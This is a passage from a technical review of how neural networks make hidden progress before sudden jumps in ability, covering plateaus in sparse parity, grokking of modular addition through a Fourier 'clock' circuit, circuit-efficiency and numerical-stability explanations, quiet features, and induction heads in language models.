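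When the labels are pure noise, there is nothing to learn and no consistent push, so ρ should grow much more slowly. Barak and colleagues compared training on noise with training on the parity puzzle and found that ρ clearly distinguished the two while loss and accuracy on the puzzle were still flat.

This shows that the network is learning something during the plateau, but not what it is learning or when accuracy will rise. Barak and colleagues did not try to describe how ρ grows, and they warn that their definition of a progress measure admits trivial examples. For example, if a program tries every possible set of positions in a fixed order, the number of steps so far helps predict how many remain but doesn't explain how the program works. ρ would also be harder to use in a large language model, because its weights move for thousands of unrelated reasons.

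### What makes a plateau long, short or absent

Some networks had no plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the puzzle. Barak and colleagues found that wide networks began to improve immediately when their neurons raised the weighted sum to the k-th power instead of applying the ReLU rule. The error of these networks fell faster with more neurons and larger batches. ReLU networks kept their plateaus at every batch size, and Barak and colleagues did not explain the difference.

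The task also matters, because many tasks offer partial credit. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) conjectures that training time depends on a task's "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because a network can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. With d inputs, the conjectured training times are about d³ for the product and d² for the sum. The paper proves a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. If most real abilities can be learned in small leaps, progress on them stays hidden for less time than progress on sparse parity.

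Saddle points offer a more general explanation of plateaus. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Training slows almost to a halt near one. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove that for every setting of the weights where a narrow network's gradient is zero, a wider network has a matching setting where its gradient is also zero. A wide network can therefore get stuck at the best solution that one neuron or attention head could provide until a second one grows large enough to help.

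Zhang and colleagues explain this growth in some networks, including a simplified form of attention, with the same equation as in the parity network, dv/dt = v². Small initial differences grow under this equation. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is only at 0.08. The first unit lowers the loss while the second is still too small to affect it much, so the loss drops and then plateaus again.

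The theory also predicts how to change the plateaus. In simulations, adding heads shortened them in the simplified attention network, while adding neurons to a network without nonlinearities made little difference. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both. Networks with large random starting weights generally don't learn in such stages, which limits how widely the theory applies. Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two-layer networks, and part of that argument is heuristic.

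In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how the length of the first plateau depends on the size of the initial weights. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the later layers start at normal size. A small weight w then grows at a rate proportional to w^(r−1), which for r = 3 is again w². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the plateau about twice as long for r = 2, ten times for r = 3 and a hundred times for r = 4.

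A plateau's length also depends on how strongly the label is correlated with the individual inputs, which researchers can compute from the data before training. Rawal and DeWeese tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They defined escape from the plateau as the point when the growing weights pass a small threshold. After using one MNIST run to set an unknown constant, they closely predicted the escape times for other targets, other starting sizes and CIFAR-10. This forecasts the plateau's length, although escape may come well before the network reaches a useful level of accuracy.

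This theory doesn't apply to sparse parity because, when k is 2 or more, no single input correlates with the label, so the quantity that sets the speed of escape is zero. Barak and colleagues get the same growth equation from a network with multiplication built into its structure.

Rawal and DeWeese also found that when a target combines several features, the network begins to learn all of them together during the first escape. A drop in the loss at the end of a plateau therefore need not correspond to a single new feature or mechanism.

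Their proof requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies deep ReLU networks that start with small weights. It proves that along the best route away from the first saddle, one direction in the weights of the deeper layers is stronger than any other. In the sixteenth layer, it is at least twice as strong.

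Much less is certain about what happens after the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls it an open problem to prove that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout, especially in deeper networks. Even for a minimal network trained on noisy data, Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, proved where training almost always ends under certain conditions, but only conjectured that saddles shape its path there.

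## What did reverse engineering find inside grokking?

Researchers knew which weights to track for sparse parity because they had designed the task. But a network could in principle solve modular addition in many ways, so Nanda and colleagues first had to reverse-engineer a trained network. They found that it adds numbers by rotating points around a circle. The circuit for this grew over thousands of training steps while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped only when the network lost the answers it had memorised.

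### Addition as rotation

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and is trained to output their sum modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. They set weight decay to 1, which at their learning rate shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient updates halves in about 700 steps. The network fitted its training pairs early and reached nearly 100% accuracy on unseen pairs after about 10,000 epochs.

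The network's method resembles a clock with 113 hours. Each number has a position on the dial, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add 100 and 20, the clock turns by 318.6° and then by 63.7°, which makes 382.3°. That is one full turn plus 22.3°, the position of 7. The full turn has the effect of subtracting 113 from 120.

The network runs several of these clocks at different speeds. On the clock with frequency k, each step of 1 turns the hand by the angle w = 2πk/113. The network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of activations, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using the standard identities

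cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights compare this combined angle with that of every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less for any other c. The network adds the cosines from all its clocks to get the logit for c, the score it later converts into a probability.

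The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One clock would make a poor adder, because some wrong answer always scores almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 turns the hand by 14 × 8 = 112 places, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998. The other clocks disagree about that answer. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
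|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Among the wrong answers, one that is off by 16 scores highest, but still 2.4 below the correct answer. With a single clock, the gap would be about 0.0015, so the network would need very large weights to give the correct answer a high probability.

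### How good is the evidence for this reading?

After noticing the periodic patterns, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the network's embedding. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies. The quantities that these weights read from the neurons closely match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93% to 98% of their variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, even though there are 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs.

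The ablations are stronger evidence than the periodic patterns themselves, because a network could contain such patterns without relying on them. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the test loss by 70%, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves unexplained seems to be noise rather than a missing part of the algorithm. Blocking the ten directions through which the neurons pass on the sines and cosines of the five frequencies raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

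The researchers also replaced individual parts of the network with formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each behave much like a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and substituting those polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Few networks have been explained this thoroughly, though all of this evidence concerns the fully trained model.

### Following the circuit through training

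Nanda and colleagues turned two of these ablations into progress measures. To compute the restricted loss, they take a checkpoint's logits, keep only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and calculate the loss from what remains. The restricted loss falls as the clock circuit improves, even if other parts of the network still make the network's answers wrong.

For the excluded loss, they instead remove the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training examples. This barely affects a network that has memorised those examples, because memorised answers are spread thinly over all the frequencies, but it raises the loss of a network that relies on the clocks. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network is coming to depend on the clocks even for sums it had already memorised.

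They tracked two more numbers. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The sum of the squared weights shows what weight decay is doing. The measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
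| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | almost flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay drives both phases.

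For most of circuit formation, the network has a working method for addition but still gets unseen sums wrong, because its logits add the output of the clocks to the output of the memorised material, which is useless or harmful on those sums. Suppose that on a typical unseen sum the memorised part puts a wrong answer 6 points ahead of the right one. If the clocks' contribution in favour of the right answer grows from 0 to 5 points, the answer is still wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. If weight decay then cuts the memorised part's contribution from 6 points to 4, the answer becomes right. Many unseen sums are in a similar position, so their answers become right at about the same time.

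These figures are invented, but a direct check supports the explanation. When the experimenters kept only the key frequencies at earlier checkpoints, accuracy on the sums was higher than the full network's, so the ability to generalise was already present but obscured by noise.

While memorisation is the network's only way to get the training sums right, the gradient restores whatever weight decay takes from the memorised weights. Once the clocks get those sums right by themselves, the memorised weights do little to reduce the training loss, so the gradient stops restoring them and weight decay removes them.

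### Other networks and other tasks

Four more networks, trained with different seeds, learned the same algorithm and went through the same three phases. The key frequencies differed between runs, and each of the four used three or four of them, while the first network used five. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times.

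The amount of training data had a large effect. With 30% to 50% of the pairs, the network grokked, and less data meant a longer delay. With 60% or more it generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed the modulus. Networks adding modulo 53 never generalised at the original weight decay but grokked when it was five times stronger. Networks adding modulo 401 generalised immediately on 20% or 30% of the pairs and never on 5% or 10%. The number of examples alone can't explain this, since 5% of the pairs modulo 401 is about 8,000, twice the training set on which the main network grokked.

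Two-layer transformers also showed some grokking, and their excluded loss changed fairly smoothly beforehand. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the clock algorithm.

Without weight decay or a substitute, the main network did not grok. Its excluded loss never rose, so the clock circuit apparently didn't form. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, worked as a substitute at rates of 20% and 50%, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. The Gini coefficient of the embeddings can stay low even when a network solves the task. It was only 0.19 to 0.26 in the dropout networks, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks with weight decay, so someone watching for a high value would have missed the dropout networks' success.

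Nanda and colleagues also trained networks on three other tasks, which showed that sudden learning can happen without grokking: adding five-digit numbers, continuing a repeated stretch of random tokens, and picking out the one large number in a sequence. With fresh examples at every step, the loss on all three dropped sharply, but the networks had nothing to memorise, so training and test loss fell together. Grokking appeared when the networks were restricted to 700 examples for addition and 512 for the other tasks. In five-digit addition with fresh data, the average loss had several bumps, which matched the moments when the network learned individual output tokens. One of the six tokens produced no separate bump because its drop in loss overlapped with another's.

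Cleanup explains the delay on unseen examples when data are scarce, but not the sharp drop in loss on these tasks, where there are no memorised answers to clean up. Nanda and colleagues conjecture that this drop occurs because each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts work. The gradients would then start small and grow together, much as the relevant weights do in the simplified parity network.

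### Do the measures pass the tests?

Restricted and excluded loss both start to change well before the test loss drops. The excluded loss starts to rise at about epoch 1,400, some 8,000 epochs before the drop. Both measures also change more gradually than the test loss, although the restricted loss curve bends where grokking begins, so it shows some of the same suddenness.

The causal evidence is good but incomplete. The finished network clearly depends on the key frequencies, and when a network was trained without weight decay, the circuit did not form and the network did not generalise. But weight decay also affects the rest of the network, so this experiment does not isolate the circuit's effect.

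Neither measure passes the predictive test, and the differences in timing between the five seeds show how hard that would be. Both also depend on hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the finished network and change with the seed. A variant that Nanda and colleagues mention in a footnote partly avoids this. It computes the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, and the resulting curves look broadly similar. Anyone using the variant still has to know that the network will add by means of waves. (Measures that need no known mechanism are a separate line of research.)

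Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, come closer to a measure that can be defined in advance. They trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31 and tracked what share of the variation in the neurons' activity depends only on the sum a + b. This share doesn't depend on particular frequencies, so it can be computed without a finished model. At regular points they also fitted a separate output layer to the neurons' current activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on unseen ones. This layer didn't affect the network's training.

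They chose the stretch from update 4,500 to 12,000 before starting 20 new runs. In every run, training accuracy stayed at 100% over that stretch and training loss varied by less than 8%, while the network's accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%. The share of activity that depends on the sum rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The refitted output layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did, so the neurons held enough information to generalise long before the network's own output layer used it. This delay differs in kind from the one in the transformer, where memorised material outweighed a correct signal, although the two could occur together.

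The training method was unusual because, apart from weight decay, each update moved the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient was. This keeps the network changing even when the loss is flat. The experiment therefore shows that hidden progress of this kind can happen reliably, but not how common it is under ordinary training.

Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely in grokking. They add that the numerical results from grokking have not been shown to carry over to language model pretraining, which uses far more data, different weight decay and far fewer passes over each example.

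### Why would the generalising circuit win?

By the end of memorisation the training loss is already close to zero, so it isn't obvious why training should go on to build a second solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an answer based on cost. The network minimises

prediction loss + α × ½P²,

where P is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Larger logits reduce the first term and larger weights increase the second. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If the generalising circuit is the more efficient one, the network can lower the total by shifting weight to it from the memorising circuit, even when every training answer is already right.

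Varma and colleagues argue that grokking needs three ingredients: the network has both a circuit that generalises and one that only memorises, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. They built a minimal simulation with two lookup tables in place of the circuits and varied the ingredients separately. The generalising table never took over when it was less efficient, and the test loss fell immediately when both tables learned at the same speed.

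The account can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. A generalising circuit, which actually does the addition, needs weights of the same size however many sums it has to answer. As an invented illustration, suppose that a generalising circuit needs weights of size 20 to reach a given level of confidence, while a memorising circuit needs 12 for 1,000 examples, 20 for 2,000 and 28 for 4,000. The memorising circuit then needs smaller weights than the generalising one below 2,000 examples and larger weights above. Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size.

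They tested the premise by measuring separately how large the weights had to be for memorising and for generalising. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and these needed larger weights as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost wholly on the clock algorithm needed weights of the same size however large the dataset was. Results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising circuits needed smaller weights than the generalising ones.

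The critical size also implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had reached 100% on unseen sums and continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The networks had seen no new or conflicting examples, so this wasn't ordinary forgetting caused by learning something else. The collapse happened at almost the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay penalises both circuits alike, so it doesn't change which of them needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs.

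They also looked for semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. Of 200 runs near the critical size, at least six showed it clearly, and one settled at 83% accuracy. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, partly because the theory allowed for semi-grokking but didn't require it. Many other runs stayed around middling accuracy for millions of epochs, and some of these later generalised fully.

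The efficiency account explains the direction of the change better than its timing. Varma and colleagues do not establish why generalising circuits take longer to develop or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks.

### Is weight decay really necessary?

The clearest difficulty for this account is that grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in the division network that Power and colleagues trained for a million steps. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, but deny that it is wrong. They suggest that gradient descent may also slightly favour efficient circuits, and that the speed of the change depends on both this effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows as weight decay gets weaker but still happens, though they did not test the idea.

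In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) propose a different explanation, that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. The softmax function turns a network's logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than roughly one ten-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds the others by about 17, the computer therefore records a loss of exactly zero, and the gradient for the correct answer vanishes. Learning then stalls, sometimes before the network has generalised at all.

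Networks reach this point because, once they have fitted the training set, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to scale up all the logits, which makes the network more confident without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient comes to point mostly in this direction. They argue that this explains the delay in grokking as well as the failures. When they removed the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights, networks generalised quickly, without the long period of overfitting.

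They also replaced softmax with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly than the exponential. With StableMax, networks grokked modular addition and other standard tasks without weight decay, and their weights grew substantially in the process. Grokking therefore does not require the fall in weight size that is so prominent in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

StableMax does more than prevent rounding errors. If one logit is 20 and its only rival is 0, softmax gives odds of about 485 million to one, while StableMax gives 21 to one. The loss therefore approaches zero more slowly with StableMax, and training keeps changing the network for longer. Raising numerical precision alone is a better test of the effect of rounding errors, and it helped less. With 64-bit arithmetic, the errors came later and test accuracy rose further, but the network still didn't grok at the smallest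 dataset size.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, isolate the rounding error by computing the ordinary loss in a way that never adds the tiny number to 1. Without weight decay, on the task of computing a² + b² modulo 97, a network using the standard calculation reached 61% accuracy on unseen examples, then its loss spiked and its accuracy fell to 23%. The corrected version rose smoothly to 85%. With weight decay, on addition modulo 31, the correction made all five runs grok faster and raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%.

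These spikes, which researchers call slingshots, often coincide with jumps in test accuracy, and some had suspected that they cause grokking. Nanda and colleagues had already argued that grokking does not require them, because many of their networks grokked without any, and had noticed that lowering the precision of the loss could produce them. Barron and colleagues explain why low precision has this effect. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When gradients round to zero, that average shrinks, and the next nonzero gradient causes a huge step. With the corrected loss, the spikes disappeared and the networks still generalised.

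The rounding errors don't undermine the findings about the clock algorithm and the three phases. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both computed their losses in 64-bit arithmetic, where these errors start only once the correct logit leads by about 37. But the errors do cast doubt on the claim that grokking requires weight decay or some other regulariser, because the network that failed to grok without one may have failed because it reached the limit of its numerical precision.

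Grokking without weight decay only partly undermines the efficiency account. Growing weights don't contradict it, since a network can need less weight per unit of logit even as its logits and weights both increase. But without weight decay, something else has to favor efficient solutions, and nobody has shown what. Ungrokking remains strong evidence for the account in networks trained with weight decay.

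### Are the three phases general?

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different sequence in a two-layer network without attention. They trained it to add modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2. Its test loss dropped sharply while the weights were still growing. During that drop, weight decay was already pruning surplus frequencies from each neuron, leaving one dominant. Weight decay became the main force only after about step 10,000, and from then on test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

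He and colleagues also found a difference in memorisation. Waves of all frequencies grew from the start, so the memorising network already contained a rough version of the final solution, along with a lot of clutter. In this network, circuit formation and cleanup overlap, and memorising and generalising are less clearly separated than in the transformer. The two studies used different architectures, moduli and amounts of data, any of which could account for the difference. The three phases are best taken as a description of one kind of network.

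He and colleagues also explain how each neuron ends up with its frequency. The frequencies compete, and the winner is the one that starts out largest and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are best aligned. This suggests that the starting weights contain some information about the eventual frequencies, which would ease the problem of hindsight but not remove it. The proof covers only simplified neurons with small starting weights, and it predicts only the winner within a neuron. In their network every possible frequency won in some neuron, whereas in the transformer only five out of 56 survived.

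*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition. It notes that earlier theory assumes waves are relevant by decomposing the weights into them at the outset. The paper instead tries to derive the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, dispute both the explanation and the measures. They argue that weight decay alone spreads the embeddings of the numbers evenly, which isn't enough for grokking. The training pairs also have to cover the table of possible sums well enough that each unseen pair has a suitable training pair nearby. By choosing which pairs to train on, they could keep the highest achievable test accuracy below 100%. This fits the failures on small datasets, and implies that the arrangement of the examples matters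 as well as their number.

They consider Fourier-based measures too complicated, and propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers,

(1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

where φ(i) is the embedding of i and p is the modulus. They report that it moves almost identically to the test loss. It is certainly easier to compute, but a measure that moves with the test loss gives no advance notice, which is the main attraction of the excluded loss.

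It is also unclear what the measure means in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. If the five key frequencies have equal strength in the embedding, the trained network places consecutive numbers such as 6 and 7 unusually far apart, with a squared distance of about 13.9 units, compared with about 10.1 for an average pair of different numbers. If the measure falls in a network like this, it is probably because weight decay is shrinking all the embeddings, not because consecutive numbers in particular are moving closer together.

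## Do other tasks and language models show internal progress before the jump?

Small transformers trained on tasks quite unlike modular addition often form the parts of a solution before their loss falls. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Some information is present inside a model before its outputs reflect it, but the best-known circuit forms about as suddenly as the ability it supports.

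### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten textbook problems. These were binary addition and multiplication, five problems on graphs (points joined by lines), and three others, such as finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum. The networks saw each example at most once, so they had nothing to memorise, and any delay must have had a different cause from the delay in grokking.

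For each problem, Naidu and colleagues trained models at many computing budgets and kept the best one at each. On six of the ten problems, the loss improved little or not at all over a wide range of budgets, then dropped quickly. The loss also fell in two phases within single training runs, and when they varied only the amount of data at a fixed model size. The largest-sum problem had no slow phase with eight numbers, but developed one as longer sequences made it harder.

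Binary addition shows how progress can stay hidden. Each bit of the answer depends on two input bits and the carry from the previous position, and is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1. This is a small parity problem, so a model that has worked out only some of the three gains little or nothing, as in sparse parity. Naidu and colleagues explain the slow phase similarly.

Naidu and colleagues looked for these subroutines with linear probes, trained to read the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. When the task was adding two numbers, they probed for the carry and for the next bit of the first number, which the model will need at its next step. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, they probed for the queue of points still to be explored. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on a model with random weights. Several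 intermediate results became readable while the task loss was still stagnant or falling slowly, and they call these quiet features.

To check whether the models used them, they took trained models and shifted the activations just far enough that the probe could no longer distinguish a 0 from a 1. For comparison, they removed a random direction instead.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
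|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | queue | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

The carry clearly matters, but a loss of 0.031 still means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 97%, while guessing every bit would give a loss of 0.69. The model may therefore hold the carry in more than one place, or be able to compute it again in a later layer. Removing the next bit of the first number from the 32-bit model did much more damage, making its predictions worse than guessing.

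At 16 bits, removing that feature made no difference in either addition or multiplication. The probe could read a feature that the finished model did not need, at least not in the form the probe found. Naidu and colleagues call individual quiet features "causally necessary" for the task in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, which is too strong for this feature.

Many quiet features also became harder to read again after the jump. Naidu and colleagues suggest that models with large budgets switch to other representations, but they did not investigate this. The decline complicates using the probe as a progress measure, because a low reading could mean either that the model has barely started or that it has finished.

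Quiet features pass the test of changing before the behaviour does. They probably pass the smoothness test too, but most of the curves connect separately trained models, so they are weak evidence of how gradually any one network changed. The causal evidence is partial because nobody prevented a quiet feature from forming to see whether the jump would still happen. Naidu and colleagues also didn't try to forecast the jump. The features don't always appear in the order the algorithm would need them, so a forecaster can't track progress simply by checking for each step in turn.

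### Attention during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, interfered with training. In their main task, the network had to add neighbouring numbers modulo 17. Given 5, 14 and 9, it should copy the 5, then output 2 (5 + 14 − 17) and 6 (14 + 9 − 17). They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences of 16 numbers, using fresh examples at every step.

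To get an output right, the head has to draw on the one or two input numbers that determine it. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to these positions:

attention progress = Σ |A| over the correct positions ÷ Σ |A| over all positions,

where A is the weight that one position gives to another. (They used a form of attention that allows negative weights, hence the absolute values.) This share climbed from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150 it rose noticeably while the loss barely moved.

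Early in the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number, which requires no addition. In the rest of its output, it tended to repeat itself, and by about step 50, roughly 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions had also become nearly parallel, so later layers had little information to distinguish them.

Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. When they fixed the attention weights and embeddings at their final values and retrained the rest of the network from a random start, the plateau practically disappeared. A long plateau remained when they instead supplied the trained embeddings or the trained feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately after attention,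 so learning where to attend was evidently the slow part.

This measure passes the first three tests. It is smoother than the loss, it moves earlier, and changing the attention during training changes when the loss falls. The causal evidence is better than for quiet features, although the interventions that shortened the plateau gave the network part of the answer. They show that attention was the bottleneck, but not that its natural growth determines exactly when the loss drops. Gopalani and Hu made no forecasts, and the measure can't be computed without knowing which positions are correct.

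They also found repetitive outputs and nearly parallel representations early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open language models. These are signs of an early, degenerate phase, but they don't track the formation of any particular ability.

### The induction circuit

The standard example of a specific mechanism in language models is the pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Kemp phoned. Ada", with each word as one token. A reader would expect "Kemp" next, even if they had never seen the name before.

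The first of the two heads, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the token before it. At "Kemp", it adds to the activations the information that the previous token was "Ada". The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. When the model reaches the second "Ada", this head attends to the position marked as following "Ada", which holds "Kemp", and copies that token by raising its logit. This works for any pair of tokens, even one the model never saw in training. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form the circuit.

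Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training to find out whether induction heads account for in-context learning in general. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones because the model has more text to go on. Their score compares the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th.

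In every model with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. For large models, this is the first 1% or 2% of the run. Before that window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 below, regardless of model size. A difference of 0.4 means the extra context raises the typical probability of the right token by about 50%. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss showed a small bump.

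The errors changed as expected from the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had occurred, but worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that the circuit would be easier to build. Normally an induction head can find "Kemp" only after a previous-token head has marked it. In the modified models, each head could blend the key of a token, the vector other tokens use to find it, with the key of the token before:

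new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1. One-layer models now acquired the in-context learning they had otherwise lacked, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment as the kind of evidence that ablating a finished model can't provide. Olsson and colleagues did ablations too, and in small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

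"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports only correlations for large models, in some cases from just 15 checkpoints. The paper points out that a more basic change, such as learning to pass information between layers, could have produced both the induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time.

Despite this causal evidence, induction head strength is a poor progress measure. At these checkpoints, it rises about as sharply as in-context learning and in the same window. Finer checkpoints show at most a short lead. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used a version of Pythia-14M retrained with checkpoints every 100 steps, because the public ones were too far apart. The scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before a separate measure of how strongly repeated stretches of text influence one another in training. In *Predicting the Emergence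 of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that accuracy at recalling the repeated token rose slightly after the head scores. But the token's average rank improved at the same time as the head scores, so the delay may arise because accuracy counts only the cases where the token ranks first.

The previous-token head is a more natural precursor because the induction head normally can't work without it, but that alone doesn't make it a good predictor. Baherwani and colleagues also found abrupt attention patterns in other Pythia tasks.

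*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a much smaller model, whose training can be followed through 19 numbers. Three of them grew large, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head still formed, slightly sooner than before. In this model, at least, the induction head didn't need another structure to form first.

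Some attention heads that develop later in a language model's training strengthen gradually. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which help a model pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads strengthened from around step 16,000 until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples started to improve when the induction heads appeared, then rose slowly for the rest of training. Because the ability itself improved gradually, the growth of the function-vector heads did not precede a jump. The comparison used only eight checkpoints per model, which is enough to show that induction heads appeared earlier but not to measure how suddenly they appeared.

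### Information that the output layer cannot yet use

Most of the studies above use a model's outputs to judge when it gained an ability. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can date the ability too late, because a language model's last stage, which turns its internal state into predictions, also has to be learned.

That stage is the unembedding matrix, or readout. It has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies its final hidden state, the list of activations it has computed at the current position, by the token's row and adds up the results:

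logit of token v = h · w(v).

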